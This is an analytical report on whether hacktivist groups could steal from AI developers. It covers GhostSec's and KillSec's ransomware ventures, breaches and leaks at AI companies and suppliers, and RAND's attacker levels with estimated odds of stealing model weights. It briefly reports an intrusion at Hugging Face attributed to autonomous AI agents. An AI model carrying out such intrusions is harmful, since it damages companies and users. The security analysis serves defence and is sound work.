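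GhostSec announced on 15 May 2024 that it had raised enough money and was returning to hacktivism. Its leader, who uses the name Sebastian Dante Alexander, said in an interview for The Record's *Road to redemption* that hacking tools and larger operations, such as attacks on industrial systems, had cost more than the group could afford. The group had first sold stolen databases and charged a small fee for a private Telegram channel, and then developed GhostLocker.

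GhostSec stopped taking part in GhostLocker and handed the software to Stormous, though Alexander said the group had "retired" it. A year later, Stormous was still running a ransomware service that, according to Rapid7, appeared to be a continuation of GhostLocker.

The group says it also kept working for money. It told Red Hot Cyber in June 2025 that an Italian company had hired it for work in North Macedonia and then to attack a company in Sardinia, which GhostSec assumed was the client's competitor. It said this was its first such contract but not its last. GhostSec defended paid attacks that fit its political aims and claimed that the Sardinian company deserved it. Nobody has publicly confirmed the story. If it is true, GhostSec kept selling its skills after it gave up ransomware, and a paying client had some influence over whom it attacked.

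Alexander also described plans to attack Israeli companies and agencies and to release more leaks from Mexico. He promoted NewBlood, a training programme that GhostSec had started a few years earlier. It had a chat room of about 100 people and taught newcomers to avoid arrest and to attack websites, networks and industrial systems. Such training could raise a group's skill more directly than ransomware does, but it is unknown how many of the 100 became competent intruders.

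### What could crime buy?

A hacktivist group can gain from crime in at least five ways, and the evidence that GhostSec did so varies.

| Source of capability | How it could help | Evidence for GhostSec |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Pays for servers, tools and time | Alexander says crime funded operations; the amount is unknown |
| Rented malware | Saves a group from writing its own | GhostSec was the seller, though it may have used others' code |
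| Purchased access | Skips the search for a way in | None in the analyses by Cisco Talos or Rapid7 |
| Stolen credentials | Lets an intruder log in as an employee | GhostSec released GhostStealer, a program of the type that collects passwords; its results are unknown |
| Experienced partners | Pass on skills and contacts | Joint attacks with Stormous; what GhostSec learned is unknown |

Income is the best-supported of these, but it may have been modest. The largest ransom shown on the joint leak site was $500,000, and Talos could not tell whether anyone had paid it. KillSec, another hacktivist group that turned to ransomware, took 20% of each affiliate's ransom, according to TechRadar's *Police take down dangerous KillSec ransomware gang*. At that rate, a $500,000 payment would have given GhostSec and Stormous $100,000 to share, about four times DDoSecrets' annual budget. That would pay for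 many servers, but it wouldn't employ several specialists for long.

Money can also buy the first step of an intrusion. Romanian prosecutors say KillSec's members bought login details on the dark web, according to Clubic's *À 16 ans, il est soupçonné d’avoir dirigé un groupe de ransomware*. With a working password, an intruder may not need to find a software flaw or deceive an employee. Fisher spent two weeks researching a way into Hacking Team, and a purchased login could have saved most of that time.

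Purchased access is most useful to a group that doesn't mind whom it attacks, because such a group can choose from whatever is for sale. A group that wants the weights of one company's model needs a login for that company, which may not come up for sale for a long time. Even then, the login may belong to a salesperson who can't access the weights. The seller may also have sold it to others, whose clumsier attempts could alert the company. Buying access would therefore make a quick break-in much easier, but a sustained intrusion only a little easier.

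A rich enough group could try to buy a zero-day instead. Companies trade in them, and Gamma relied on a French supplier. But a supplier that sells to government contractors has good reason to refuse an anonymous activist, and an exploit for one product would help only if the target used that product. Once inside, the group would still need people who could work undetected in an unfamiliar network.

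### Better at breaking in, or only at making money?

GhostSec was stealing data before it had ransomware. Alexander said the group had already been selling its victims' databases for some time when it developed GhostLocker, so ransomware can't explain how it learned to steal them. GhostSec also said that it and Stormous were extorting victims together before GhostLocker existed. In October 2023, GhostSec gained a way to charge other hackers for software as well.

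The tools also suggest a change in how GhostSec made money. GhostLocker, like the Conti code that NB65 used, was useful only after an attacker had broken in. The two programs for gaining entry targeted websites, which GhostSec had been attacking since 2015. Nothing in Talos's analysis suggests that GhostSec found a new flaw, stayed inside a network for long or breached a well-defended victim, any of which would be good evidence of greater skill.

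Attacks that affiliates carried out are better evidence of the affiliates' ability than of GhostSec's. An affiliate using GhostLocker might have been an experienced intruder who rented it for a difficult break-in or a beginner attacking an unprotected computer, and the same leak site would have listed the victims of either.

Rapid7 reached a similar judgement about GhostSec, KillSec and FunkSec, which says it built its ransomware partly with AI. All three groups seemed able to run ransomware operations but lacked the sophistication and specialisation of leading gangs such as Cl0p and LockBit. As they moved into crime, their attacks became more opportunistic, and they chose organisations that were relatively easy to compromise. A group can make good money from such targets without learning to breach well-defended ones.

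Running ransomware attacks may even give hackers the wrong habits for stealing a closely guarded file. Locking a victim's computers reveals the intrusion immediately, and GhostLocker's ransom note gave the victim seven days to make contact. Operators who want many payments have little reason to spend six weeks inside one company, as Fisher did.

The strongest argument that ransomware made GhostSec more capable is that double extortion requires copying internal files, which is a deeper attack than flooding or defacing a website. If most of the claimed attacks were real, GhostSec and its partners had a lot of practice at it. Ransomware victims also often say little about how the attackers got in, so a real improvement could have gone unnoticed. The evidence can't rule this out, but there is much clearer evidence that GhostSec got better at making money from its attacks than that it got better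 at breaking in.

### KillSec and other groups that tried ransomware

KillSec better shows how far a group can get with ransomware, because police have seized its servers. It was defacing websites and flooding them with traffic as early as 2021, and moved into ransomware in October 2023. European authorities dismantled much of the operation on 30 September 2026. They were examining about 1,000 suspected attacks and had so far identified around 500 as successful, according to Gulf News' *Police dismantle ransomware gang allegedly run by a 16-year-old*. The security company Group-IB separately identified 274 victim organisations.

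Most of KillSec's targets were small or medium-sized, and the group often got in through poorly secured cloud storage. It later advertised for "skilled pentesters", people who test companies' defences by attacking them, but applicants without a reputation on a hacking forum could pay a $1,000 deposit instead. *Police disrupt KillSec ransomware, arrest suspected teenage leader* (Reddick, 2026) cites the security company Halcyon's assessment that KillSec's cheap service let criminals with limited technical skills carry out attacks.

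Police secured at least 110 terabytes of stolen data, according to Help Net Security's *16-year-old suspected leader of KillSec ransomware group arrested* (2026). That is far larger than RAND's estimate for a frontier model's weights, so a criminal group can evidently store files of that size. But the average across 500 successful attacks is about 220 gigabytes, roughly half of what Fisher took from Hacking Team. KillSec took its data from many victims, and none of the police accounts describes a long intrusion against a single well-guarded one.

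It is also unclear how much KillSec's hacktivists contributed to its later success. Police suspect that its administrator and main operator is a 16-year-old, who would have been about 11 in 2021. He has not been convicted, but if the police are right, somebody else was probably running KillSec when it was a hacktivist group. Criminals may later have taken over a known name, which would make KillSec poor evidence that activists become more capable through crime.

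Fewer hacktivists share GhostSec's stated reason for turning to crime than share its business model. Rapid7 found that CyberVolk had also launched a ransomware service to fund its operations, but that such efforts were rare. Some hacktivists use ransomware without wanting a ransom. Ikaruz Red Team uses it to disrupt targets and make political statements, and the pro-Ukrainian group Twelve reportedly steals, locks and deletes data without asking for payment. Trend Micro's *What is Hacktivism?* describes malware of any kind as rare among hacktivists, probably because it takes more work than a quick attack for publicity.

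### What did crime cost?

Ransomware gives more police forces a reason to pursue a group. GhostSec and Stormous claimed victims in 17 countries, and each real victim could bring in another police force. Nine countries worked together against KillSec. Ransoms also leave a trail. Spanish officers found transactions in seized cryptocurrency wallets that matched payments by victims. They had located one suspect from a profile photo, according to Clubic. Dmitry Volkov, the head of Group-IB, told ITPro (*16-year-old boy arrested for masterminding KillSec ransomware group*) that a gang can replace its servers in weeks but not the people who built the platform.

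Money and alliances also caused disputes. The security company SOCRadar says the Five Families probably expelled SiegedSec over its behaviour. GhostSec fell out with its Italian client over payment and threatened to publish the names involved. Clients who worry about exposure may hesitate to hire hackers who make such threats.

The damage to GhostSec's reputation is harder to measure. Alexander said members had been very concerned about it, though they all eventually agreed to the move into ransomware. He tried to limit the harm by banning attacks on hospitals and schools and requiring affiliates to name their targets in advance. But he said GhostSec had stopped attacks on educational institutions in 90% of cases, which implies that some went ahead. A volunteer who joined to fight Islamic State might reasonably object to that, and a whistleblower inside a company might not trust such a group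 with documents.

Recruiting affiliates also made GhostSec easier to infiltrate. LulzSec collapsed after the FBI turned one member of a small circle into an informant, whereas GhostSec advertised for strangers on Telegram. It questioned applicants about their targets, but an undercover officer could have given acceptable answers and paid the fee.

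## What can be stolen and leaked from an AI company more easily than model weights?

An AI company's emails, internal documents, source code and customer records are easier to steal than its model weights because more people and systems need copies. Staff emails and chats are probably a hacktivist's best target, since they are fairly easy to reach and could badly embarrass the company. Between 2023 and 2026, theft and carelessness exposed most kinds of this material, but no public evidence links any of the incidents to hacktivists.

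### Which targets are easiest to steal, and which would matter most?

The table ranks six targets from easiest to hardest to steal. The order is approximate because companies sometimes report thefts but rarely report failed attempts.

| Target | Why thieves can reach it | Likely political effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Records held by suppliers | They sit outside the company, where security may be weaker | Low to medium |
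| 2. User conversations | They pass through hosting companies, resellers and logs | Medium, and most of the harm falls on users |
| 3. Email and chat | Every employee has an account | Highest |
| 4. Source code | Engineers keep working copies | Low, though the commercial harm may be high |
| 5. Safety and policy documents | Fewer people read them, but copies spread through shared folders and email | High if they contradict public statements |
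| 6. Training data | Suppliers hold parts of it, but the full collection is very large | Medium, or high if it includes private material |

Emails and chats have the most political effect because they record what people said when they didn't expect the public to see it. The leak of HBGary's emails did the company more lasting harm than an outage would have. An AI company's messages might show a safety researcher asking for a delay and a manager refusing because a rival was about to release a model. Anyone could understand that exchange, and a journalist could check it by calling both people.

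An internal safety assessment could be just as damaging if it contradicted what the company had told regulators. But many such documents would reveal little new, since developers already publish long reports on their models' risks. Training data could support a claim that the company had used private or copyrighted material. A list of the data's sources would be nearly as useful for this and a much smaller file.

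User conversations are harder for hacktivists to use. A group that claims to protect people from AI would find it hard to justify publishing users' medical questions, but it could show a journalist a few conversations to prove that the company had failed to protect them.

### Why do so many people need this material?

Ordinary work spreads these files around. A support worker reads a customer's conversation to investigate a complaint, an engineer keeps code on a laptop, and a lawyer and three managers may each have a copy of the same safety document. An outside analytics company receives customers' email addresses to measure how they use the product. None of these people needs a copy of the weights, even if they use the model at work.

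A company can keep its model weights in a few places. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), says that even the second of RAND's five security levels for weights requires a company to keep them only on servers, never on laptops. A company could hardly apply the same rule to its email without disrupting most of its staff's work.

Smaller files are also quicker to copy. At 100 megabits per second, a one-gigabyte mailbox takes about 80 seconds, a thousandth of the time needed for a terabyte of weights. Half of a weights file generally won't run, but part of a mailbox may still be enough for a hack-and-leak, since one damaging email can be sufficient.

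### From OpenAI's staff forum to Mistral's source code

In 2023 a hacker got into an online forum for OpenAI's employees and gained access to internal secrets, according to GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us*, which cites the *New York Times*. It is unclear how the hacker got in. OpenAI told its staff but not the public. Some employees worried that if a private individual could do this, China could too.

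A staff forum is a good target for a hack-and-leak because it may contain candid opinions as well as technical secrets. The hacker seems to have acted without a state or a criminal gang, which makes this the closest of these cases to what a lone hacktivist might do. But there is no sign that the hacker published anything or had a political motive.

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally released about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms*, an AI-written summary in the organisation's incident database, attributes the leak to an error in packaging the software for release. The code revealed proprietary technology and internal plans, but it did not include the model that the tool relies on. That month Anthropic also reportedly left nearly 3,000 internal files exposed by accident.

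A hacktivist needs very little skill to copy files that a company has accidentally made public. The hard part is finding them before the company notices its mistake. The hacktivist also can't choose what the company exposes or when, so these mistakes make a leak more likely at some point but don't help much with obtaining a particular document.

In May 2026 a group called TeamPCP claimed to have stolen 450 repositories (collections of project files) containing source code and training data from Mistral AI, a French developer. It threatened to leak them if nobody bought them, according to the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach*, another AI-written summary. Mistral confirmed a breach and linked it to a contaminated software development kit, a package of code for building other programs. It said the breach had not affected its core systems or user data.

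Mistral's confirmation makes the theft credible but doesn't establish that TeamPCP had 450 repositories. The offer to sell suggests that the group wanted money. A hacktivist would gain most from publishing the code, which would reduce what a buyer would pay for it.

Attackers can reach many AI companies at once by contaminating software that those companies use. In March 2026, attackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a program that passes users' requests to different AI models. The code could read every request and response on the affected systems, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* (2026). Attackers who use this method can't be sure that the company they most want to embarrass will be among the victims.

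### How one supplier exposed several companies

Fireworks AI, a California company that runs open-weight models for other businesses and has more than 10,000 customers, discovered a break-in on 6 October 2026. The attackers took billing information and digital keys that gave access to other systems. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers' personal information* reported that they had used an employee's login. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reported that investigators blamed a well-known criminal group that was after money.

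On 24 October attackers got in again, this time through a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines. They accessed tens of thousands of files, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Greig calls these attackers cybercriminals too, but UNN reported that nobody had identified them. Fireworks hired Palo Alto Networks to investigate, replaced the compromised credentials, removed unnecessary access rights and improved its monitoring.

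The thieves also copied some customers' model weights, according to Cybernews, an exception to the general rule that weights are harder to steal than other data. Fireworks works with open models, so the files were probably customers' adapted versions of them, not the weights of a closed frontier model. UNN describes some of the stolen models as partly finished. Still, a company that gives its weights to a supplier depends on that supplier's security as well as its own.

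One stolen key let an intruder into several systems at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Fireworks AI held the key, which opened a storage area that Cursor used to share data with it. The intruder copied records of customers' coding sessions from there, most of them from 2025. Some of those records contained working credentials, which the intruder used to get into Cursor's other online tools and find old source code and customer support data. On 29 October the intruder put an altered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*.

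The altered extension stayed there for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users. It was meant to give the attackers lasting access to users' computers, but programming errors probably stopped it from working on many of those machines, according to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*. Cursor took the marketplace offline, replaced the exposed credentials and stopped sending requests through Fireworks. As at HBGary, each system the intruder entered held something that gave access to the next, but here the systems belonged to different companies.

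Intruders who hacked Fireworks AI stole transcripts of customers' chats with the AI in Notion, an app for notes and documents. At first the companies thought the intruders had taken only artificial test data. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* reports that Notion learned of the breach on 2 November and cut its connection to Fireworks the next day, but did not have a final list of the stolen data until 8 November. The theft affected less than 1% of workspaces. Most of the records had no author's name, but they included whatever people had typed.

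If the transcripts came from the 24 October break-in, Notion needed 15 days to find out exactly what it had lost. A hacktivist could have published the transcripts before Notion could give its customers reliable information.

Uber also lost data through Fireworks, including the driver's licence details of 7,870 people in three American states alone. This sort of theft may do little for a political campaign, because an activist who wanted to embarrass an AI developer would get data such as drivers' home addresses, and would probably embarrass Uber instead.

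Attackers have also breached suppliers to the leading AI developers. In November 2025 an attacker stole data from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used. The data included the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some developers who build software on OpenAI's models, but not their passwords, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach*. OpenAI disclosed this breach publicly, unlike the one in 2023. It also stopped using Mixpanel and began reviewing its other suppliers.

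Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers, reportedly suffered a breach too. A training data supplier can hold more revealing material than an analytics company, because the tasks a developer orders may show what it wants its next model to learn.

### How did outsiders get hold of users' conversations?

Users' conversations often pass through several companies. A business may send its requests to a router, which chooses a hosting company to run the model and return the answer. Both the router and the host can read the text. Researchers cited by Help Net Security planted monitored credentials in requests to 400 free routers and found that 17 of the routers later tried to use them.

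In November 2026 the security company Dragos reported a larger test. Between July and November its researchers sent AI models about two million prompts, each containing a unique web link or credential. If someone used one, the researchers knew which prompt that person had read. They concluded that attackers had been stealing data from three hosting companies for months without any of the three noticing, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).

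At one company, a thief copied every test request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. Some were marked "Zero Data Retention", a setting that tells the host not to store the text. The setting didn't protect them because the thief copied requests as they arrived. Real customers' requests passed through the same systems, so the thief almost certainly copied those too.

Some people read users' prompts without breaking into anything. Sellers on one marketplace offered cheap access to models and logged what customers sent. Dragos also found that an unnamed Chinese AI lab had opened links from more than half of the test prompts sent to its models.

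OpenRouter, which routed the prompts, removed three hosting companies from its service and warned customers who might be affected. It also withdrew the Zero Data Retention label from 125 of the connections it offered. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* names the companies as Together AI, Phala and Novita, but Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had identified them.

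The three companies published differing explanations. Together AI said an AI coding assistant had exposed a credential, which an outsider used to download stored prompts. Phala said an attacker had compromised a server. Novita said it had mistakenly sent some requests to the wrong company between May and November. If ENTER.CO is right about the names, at least one of the three leaks may have been an accident rather than a break-in.

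Conversations can also leak without being stolen. According to Cybernews' *Millions could be exposed as AI chatbots spill data*, the Pakistani app developer Vyro AI left 116 gigabytes of logs on an open server. The logs included users' prompts and the tokens that kept them logged in. The server may have been publicly visible for months before researchers found it.

### Were any of the thieves hacktivists?

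None of these incidents is known to be the work of hacktivists. Anthropic's exposures and Vyro's open server were accidents. The thefts from Mistral, Fireworks and Mixpanel and the break-ins at the hosting companies were crimes. The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI was probably a crime too, but the hacker's motive is unknown. In July 2026 an intruder also reached internal datasets and credentials at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes that attack to an autonomous system of AI agents.

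Criminals have good financial reasons to attack AI suppliers. Greig reports that Google's investigators described a trade in stolen access to AI models that cost some victims more than $100,000 in a single day. Buyers can use a model without having its weights, as the unauthorised users of Anthropic's Claude Mythos could.

Hacktivists could probably carry out some of these thefts. Several began with a stolen login or an exposed key, and hacktivists have used stolen passwords since at least 2011. The attackers who disrupted Aeroflot also entered through a small contractor. But an activist who objects to one developer can't pick the easiest victim, the way these criminals could. The losses at OpenAI and Anthropic in these cases were also more limited than those at Fireworks, which is weak evidence that the leading developers are harder to steal from.

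### Why is know-how harder to confine than a weights file?

Apart from its weights, a developer's most valuable secrets include what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to train and run. A single technique may exist in code, a design document, a chat message and the memories of the people who developed it. Even if the company secures the code, a thief can look for the technique elsewhere.

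Some of these ideas, unlike a weights file, are also short enough to convey in conversation. Participants in the researchers' workshop said that an insight as important as the attention mechanism, which modern language models rely on, could leak through an overheard phone call.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal know-how. Most also apply to weights, but six are new, including hiring or questioning former employees, drawing secrets out of someone in conversation, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The researchers asked 20 experts which attackers could use each method. The experts judged that even amateurs with a few days and $1,000 could exploit several weaknesses, such as exposed credentials, badly configured systems and contaminated software. These ratings are opinions from a small group, but the thefts of 2026 involved some of the same weaknesses.

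Know-how is less useful to most hacktivists than to a rival developer. Someone who steals a training method still needs computing power, data and engineers to use it, whereas stolen weights are a finished model. Publishing the method would give it to every competitor that has those resources, so activists who wanted to slow AI development could speed it up instead.

RAND researchers propose five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) for protecting know-how. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and builds on the matching security level for weights.

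| Level | Meant to stop | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Monitoring of important devices and detection of intruders |
| ISL2 | Skilled individuals | Need-to-know sharing, encrypted devices, exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Formal separation of projects, no personal devices for research, checks on outside code |
| ISL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Isolated networks, two-person access to the most sensitive material, travel rules |
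| ISL5 | Top-priority state operations | No remote work on the know-how, separate suppliers for different projects, possibly living quarters on site |

The main addition is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people or systems hold all of it. At ISL2, the company informally shares information only with the teams that need it. At ISL3, it defines its compartments, records who has access to each one and enforces the limits with software. An intruder who steals one researcher's login would then get one project's secrets instead of the whole company's.

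ISL3 would also address some of the weaknesses behind the thefts of 2026. It requires a company to audit the outside software it uses, which could help against contaminated packages like the one at Mistral. The company must also grant powerful access rights only when someone needs them, which could limit what a thief can do with an employee's login.

Compartments reduce productivity because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects. The experts mostly agreed about the measures in ISL1 and ISL2, which are close to normal good practice, but disagreed about whether the stricter measures were worth the lost productivity. A company can also choose different levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its know-how at level 2. It would be prepared for most state operations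 against its weights, but a criminal syndicate might still be able to steal its research.

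## Where do hacktivists fall on the attacker capability scales used for AI developers?

Most hacktivist break-ins fall at the first or second of RAND's five attacker levels. The long intrusions at Aeroflot and Rosstat probably reach the bottom of the third. According to the experts RAND consulted, attackers at the third level have many more ways to get at a model's weights than those at the lower two.

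RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) sorts attackers by operational capacity (OC), meaning the people, time and money behind a particular operation.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
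| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

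Each attacker level has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. A company at SL2 can likely stop most OC2 operations, and a company at SL3 can likely stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Nevo and colleagues say only that SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations.

The levels classify operations rather than groups, so a skilled group that attacks organisations at random counts as OC1 or OC2 while it does so, even if it could do more. Each definition also sets the upper limit of its level. An operation that clearly exceeds what one capable person could do in several weeks therefore belongs in OC3, even if it falls well short of what ten professionals could do with $1 million.

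OC3 covers a very wide range of operations. The budget ceiling rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3. If "several weeks" means four weeks and "several months" means four months, labour also rises about fortyfold from OC2 to OC3.

Nevo and colleagues acknowledge that a single scale simplifies attackers, who differ in money, expertise, numbers, infrastructure and existing access. The simplification is a particular problem when rating hacktivists, who may have months to spare and almost no money.

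### Which level fits each known case?

RAND's definitions don't mention hacktivists, so the placements below are estimates based on how many people took part, how long they spent and what they had to do.

| Operation | People and time | Estimated level |
|---|---|---|
| Flooding a website | A crowd or a network of hijacked computers, for hours or days | Not on the scale |
| HBGary Federal, 2011 | A small crew, for a weekend | OC1 to OC2 |
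| Stratfor, 2011 | One main intruder and several helpers, for three weeks | OC2 |
| Hacking Team, 2015 | Apparently one person, for six weeks plus earlier research | Top of OC2 |
| GhostSec's ransomware, 2023 to 2024 | A small group and its affiliates; time per victim unknown | OC1 to OC2 |
| Aeroflot, 2025 | Two groups, for at least eight weeks | Bottom of OC3 |
| Rosstat, 2026 | The same two groups, for six months by their own account | Bottom of OC3 |

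The scale doesn't cover floods of traffic because they aren't among the 38 methods of stealing weights. Even many such attacks would not show a group's level on the scale, though the group may have members with other skills.

The weekend break-in at HBGary relied on common security mistakes, which fits OC1. But several intruders took part, and together they had more expertise than one hobbyist would.

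RAND's OC2 category describes a lone attacker. More than one person took part in AntiSec's hack of Stratfor, but Jeremy Hammond did most of the work of taking over the network, in under two weeks. If AntiSec had needed to replace the server that an FBI informant supplied, that probably wouldn't have raised the operation to OC3.

Phineas Fisher's theft from Hacking Team comes closest to RAND's definition of OC2. The operation's cost is unknown, but one person with a few rented servers could have kept it under $10,000. The theft belongs at the top of OC2 because Fisher claims to have found a new software flaw, and RAND's experts expected an OC2 attacker to fail at that more often than not. If a state supplied the flaw instead, the operation had resources that OC2 doesn't include.

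GhostSec's income from crime doesn't by itself move it up the scale, because a group with money may still send one moderately skilled person after easy victims. The estimate for GhostSec is a range because its affiliates' abilities are mostly unknown.

The Aeroflot and Rosstat intrusions exceed OC2 because in each case a team stayed inside a large organisation, or kept returning to it, for months. They probably fall well short of the top of OC3, since the Cyber Partisans have only a handful of intruders and there is no public evidence that either group had close to $1 million. If Ukrainian intelligence did help, the operations might belong in OC4.

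An OC level describes the attacker's resources, not the victim's defences, and the defences at both Hacking Team and Aeroflot were weak. These cases are good evidence that hacktivists can assemble an OC2 operation, and fairly good evidence that a few can assemble a small OC3 one. They are much weaker evidence that an operation of that size would succeed against a company at SL2 or SL3.

### How did RAND score attackers' chances?

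RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and eight of those worked in information security. Another six worked on information security for governments, and six were prominent in the security industry. The rest were two specialists in insider threats and four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers.

The researchers asked the experts how likely each level of attacker was to succeed with each method. They then showed the experts draft scores, collected objections and held in-person workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and the researchers encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or general comments instead of numbers. The published scores are therefore a rough summary of expert opinion rather than an average of 32 answers. The researchers overruled experts who called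 a method infeasible for attackers who had already used it.

A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success. A score of 2 means 20% to 40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. The victim is an average technology company at SL1, with only the security measures that nearly every company has. A successful attack only has to bring the attacker closer to the weights.

The following scores show most clearly what an attacker gains by moving from OC2 to OC3.

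| Method | OC2 | OC3 |
|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (deceiving staff) | 4 | 5 |
| Widening access after getting in | 3 | 5 |
| Finding and using an individual zero-day | 2 | 4 |
| Compromising software or services the company uses | 2 | 4 |
| Bribery or other cooperation from staff | 1 | 4 |

An OC2 attacker is nearly as good as an OC3 attacker at deceiving employees, but further behind at widening access once inside. A lone OC2 attacker has roughly an even chance of doing so, while a professional OC3 team usually succeeds. This suggests that many OC2 attackers would get into an average company but fail to widen their access. Their initial access may be enough for a hack-and-leak, but it usually wouldn't be enough to steal the model weights.

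OC3 attackers also have more alternatives when a method fails. OC2 attackers score 4 or higher on only two of the 38 methods, social engineering and exploiting flaws that the victim could have fixed with an available update. OC3 attackers score 4 or higher on 13. A company that trained its staff well and kept its software up to date would remove an OC2 attacker's two best options, but an OC3 attacker would still have 11 good ones.

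The experts' views on digital attacks, such as stolen passwords and software flaws, varied relatively little. They disagreed much more about suppliers and about bribery and other methods that rely on people. The first three gaps in the table are therefore better supported than the last two. The experts also agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about state attackers, which makes the scores more useful for judging hacktivists than intelligence agencies.

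The bribery score may also fit hacktivists badly because RAND's category covers cooperation as well as bribes. An OC2 attacker with $10,000 has little to offer a well-paid engineer. But a political group, unlike a criminal with the same budget, may be able to find an employee who agrees with it and wants no money.

### What would a chain of these attacks look like?

Stealing the weights would usually take several of these methods in a row. For example, an attacker might deceive an employee to get in, widen that access, and then find a copy of the weights that is less carefully protected than the main one. RAND scores the last step 2 for OC2 and 3 for OC3. The middle of each range gives the following chances.

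| Step | OC2 | OC3 |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving an employee | 70% | 90% |
| Widening access | 50% | 90% |
| Finding a less secure copy | 30% | 50% |
| All three | About 10% | About 40% |

An OC2 attacker has about a 10% chance of completing all three steps (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105), and an OC3 attacker has about a 40% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405). The OC3 attacker is moderately better at each step but about four times as likely to complete all three.

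Many attackers could also try. If ten lone hackers (OC2) each had an independent 10.5% chance of getting the weights, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.895¹⁰, or about 67%. On these estimates, that is higher than the chance that one professional team would succeed.

The middle of each range is an arbitrary choice. With the lowest figures in the OC2 ranges, one attacker's chance of success is about 5%, and the chance that at least one of ten attackers succeeds is 39%. With the highest figures, these chances rise to about 19% and 88%. These calculations do not allow for any disagreement among the experts.

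### Why isn't this a forecast for a frontier developer?

The steps in a theft often aren't independent, since one administrator's password may open several systems, as it did at Hacking Team. In such cases, multiplying the chances of success at each step makes the theft look harder than it is.

The scores may also account for the difficulty of some earlier steps. Nevo and colleagues asked the experts to consider whether an attacker could carry out any other attacks a method depends on, so an expert who gave OC2 attackers a 2 for finding a less secure copy may have allowed for the difficulty of getting into the network. In the extreme case, the last step's score covers the whole chain, which gives a 30% chance of success for OC2 and 50% for OC3. The OC3 attacker would then be less than twice as likely to succeed as the OC2 attacker, rather than four times as likely.

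The ten attempts are even less likely to be independent if all the attackers choose the same company. Suppose the 30% is the chance that a less secure copy exists. If there is no such copy, all ten attackers fail. If there is one, each has a 35% chance of completing the first two steps, and at least one of the ten almost certainly does. The overall chance is then about 30%, not 67%, because more attempts can't create a less secure copy.

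Early failures may also make later attempts harder. A company that catches one attacker deceiving its staff can warn everyone before the next one tries. But attackers who share what they learned may improve over time. LulzSec and AntiSec members shared access and advice, so their attempts were not independent either.

The chain also ends too early, when the attacker finds a copy. The attacker still has to get terabytes of data out of the network without being caught, and none of the three scores clearly includes that step.

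The largest problem is that the scores are for an average company at SL1. A developer that keeps its weights in a few closely monitored places may not have a less secure copy elsewhere for an attacker to find. If better security halved the attacker's chance of success at each of the three steps, the chance of completing all of them would fall by a factor of eight, to about 1.3% for OC2 and 5% for OC3. The halving is only an illustration, since outsiders can't measure a developer's defences well enough to estimate the actual reduction.

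RAND's scores could make typical attackers at each level look more capable than they are, because each score is supposed to represent whichever member of the level is best at that method. For OC3, the best person to deceive employees might be a criminal and the best person to widen access might be an insider. Multiplying their scores describes an attacker with both strengths, who may not exist. However, a note to the scores refers to a "single arbitrary actor", so it is unclear how consistently the experts applied this rule.

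The scores could also be too low. The public hears about only some successful attacks, and attackers may have methods that the experts didn't know about. The scores date from 2024, and Nevo and colleagues marked social engineering as a method that could change very rapidly.

The calculation supports the view that a professional team would do considerably better than a lone hacker against the same ordinary company, but it can't show whether a hacktivist has a 10%, 1% or 0.01% chance of stealing a frontier model.

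### Do AI companies plan for hacktivists?

Anthropic has listed hacktivists among the attackers it wants to stop. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) tied security requirements to the abilities of the company's models. The ASL-2 standard required security that could likely stop most opportunistic attackers, which is close to RAND's SL2. The stricter ASL-3 standard required the company to show that it was "highly protected" against most attempts to steal weights.

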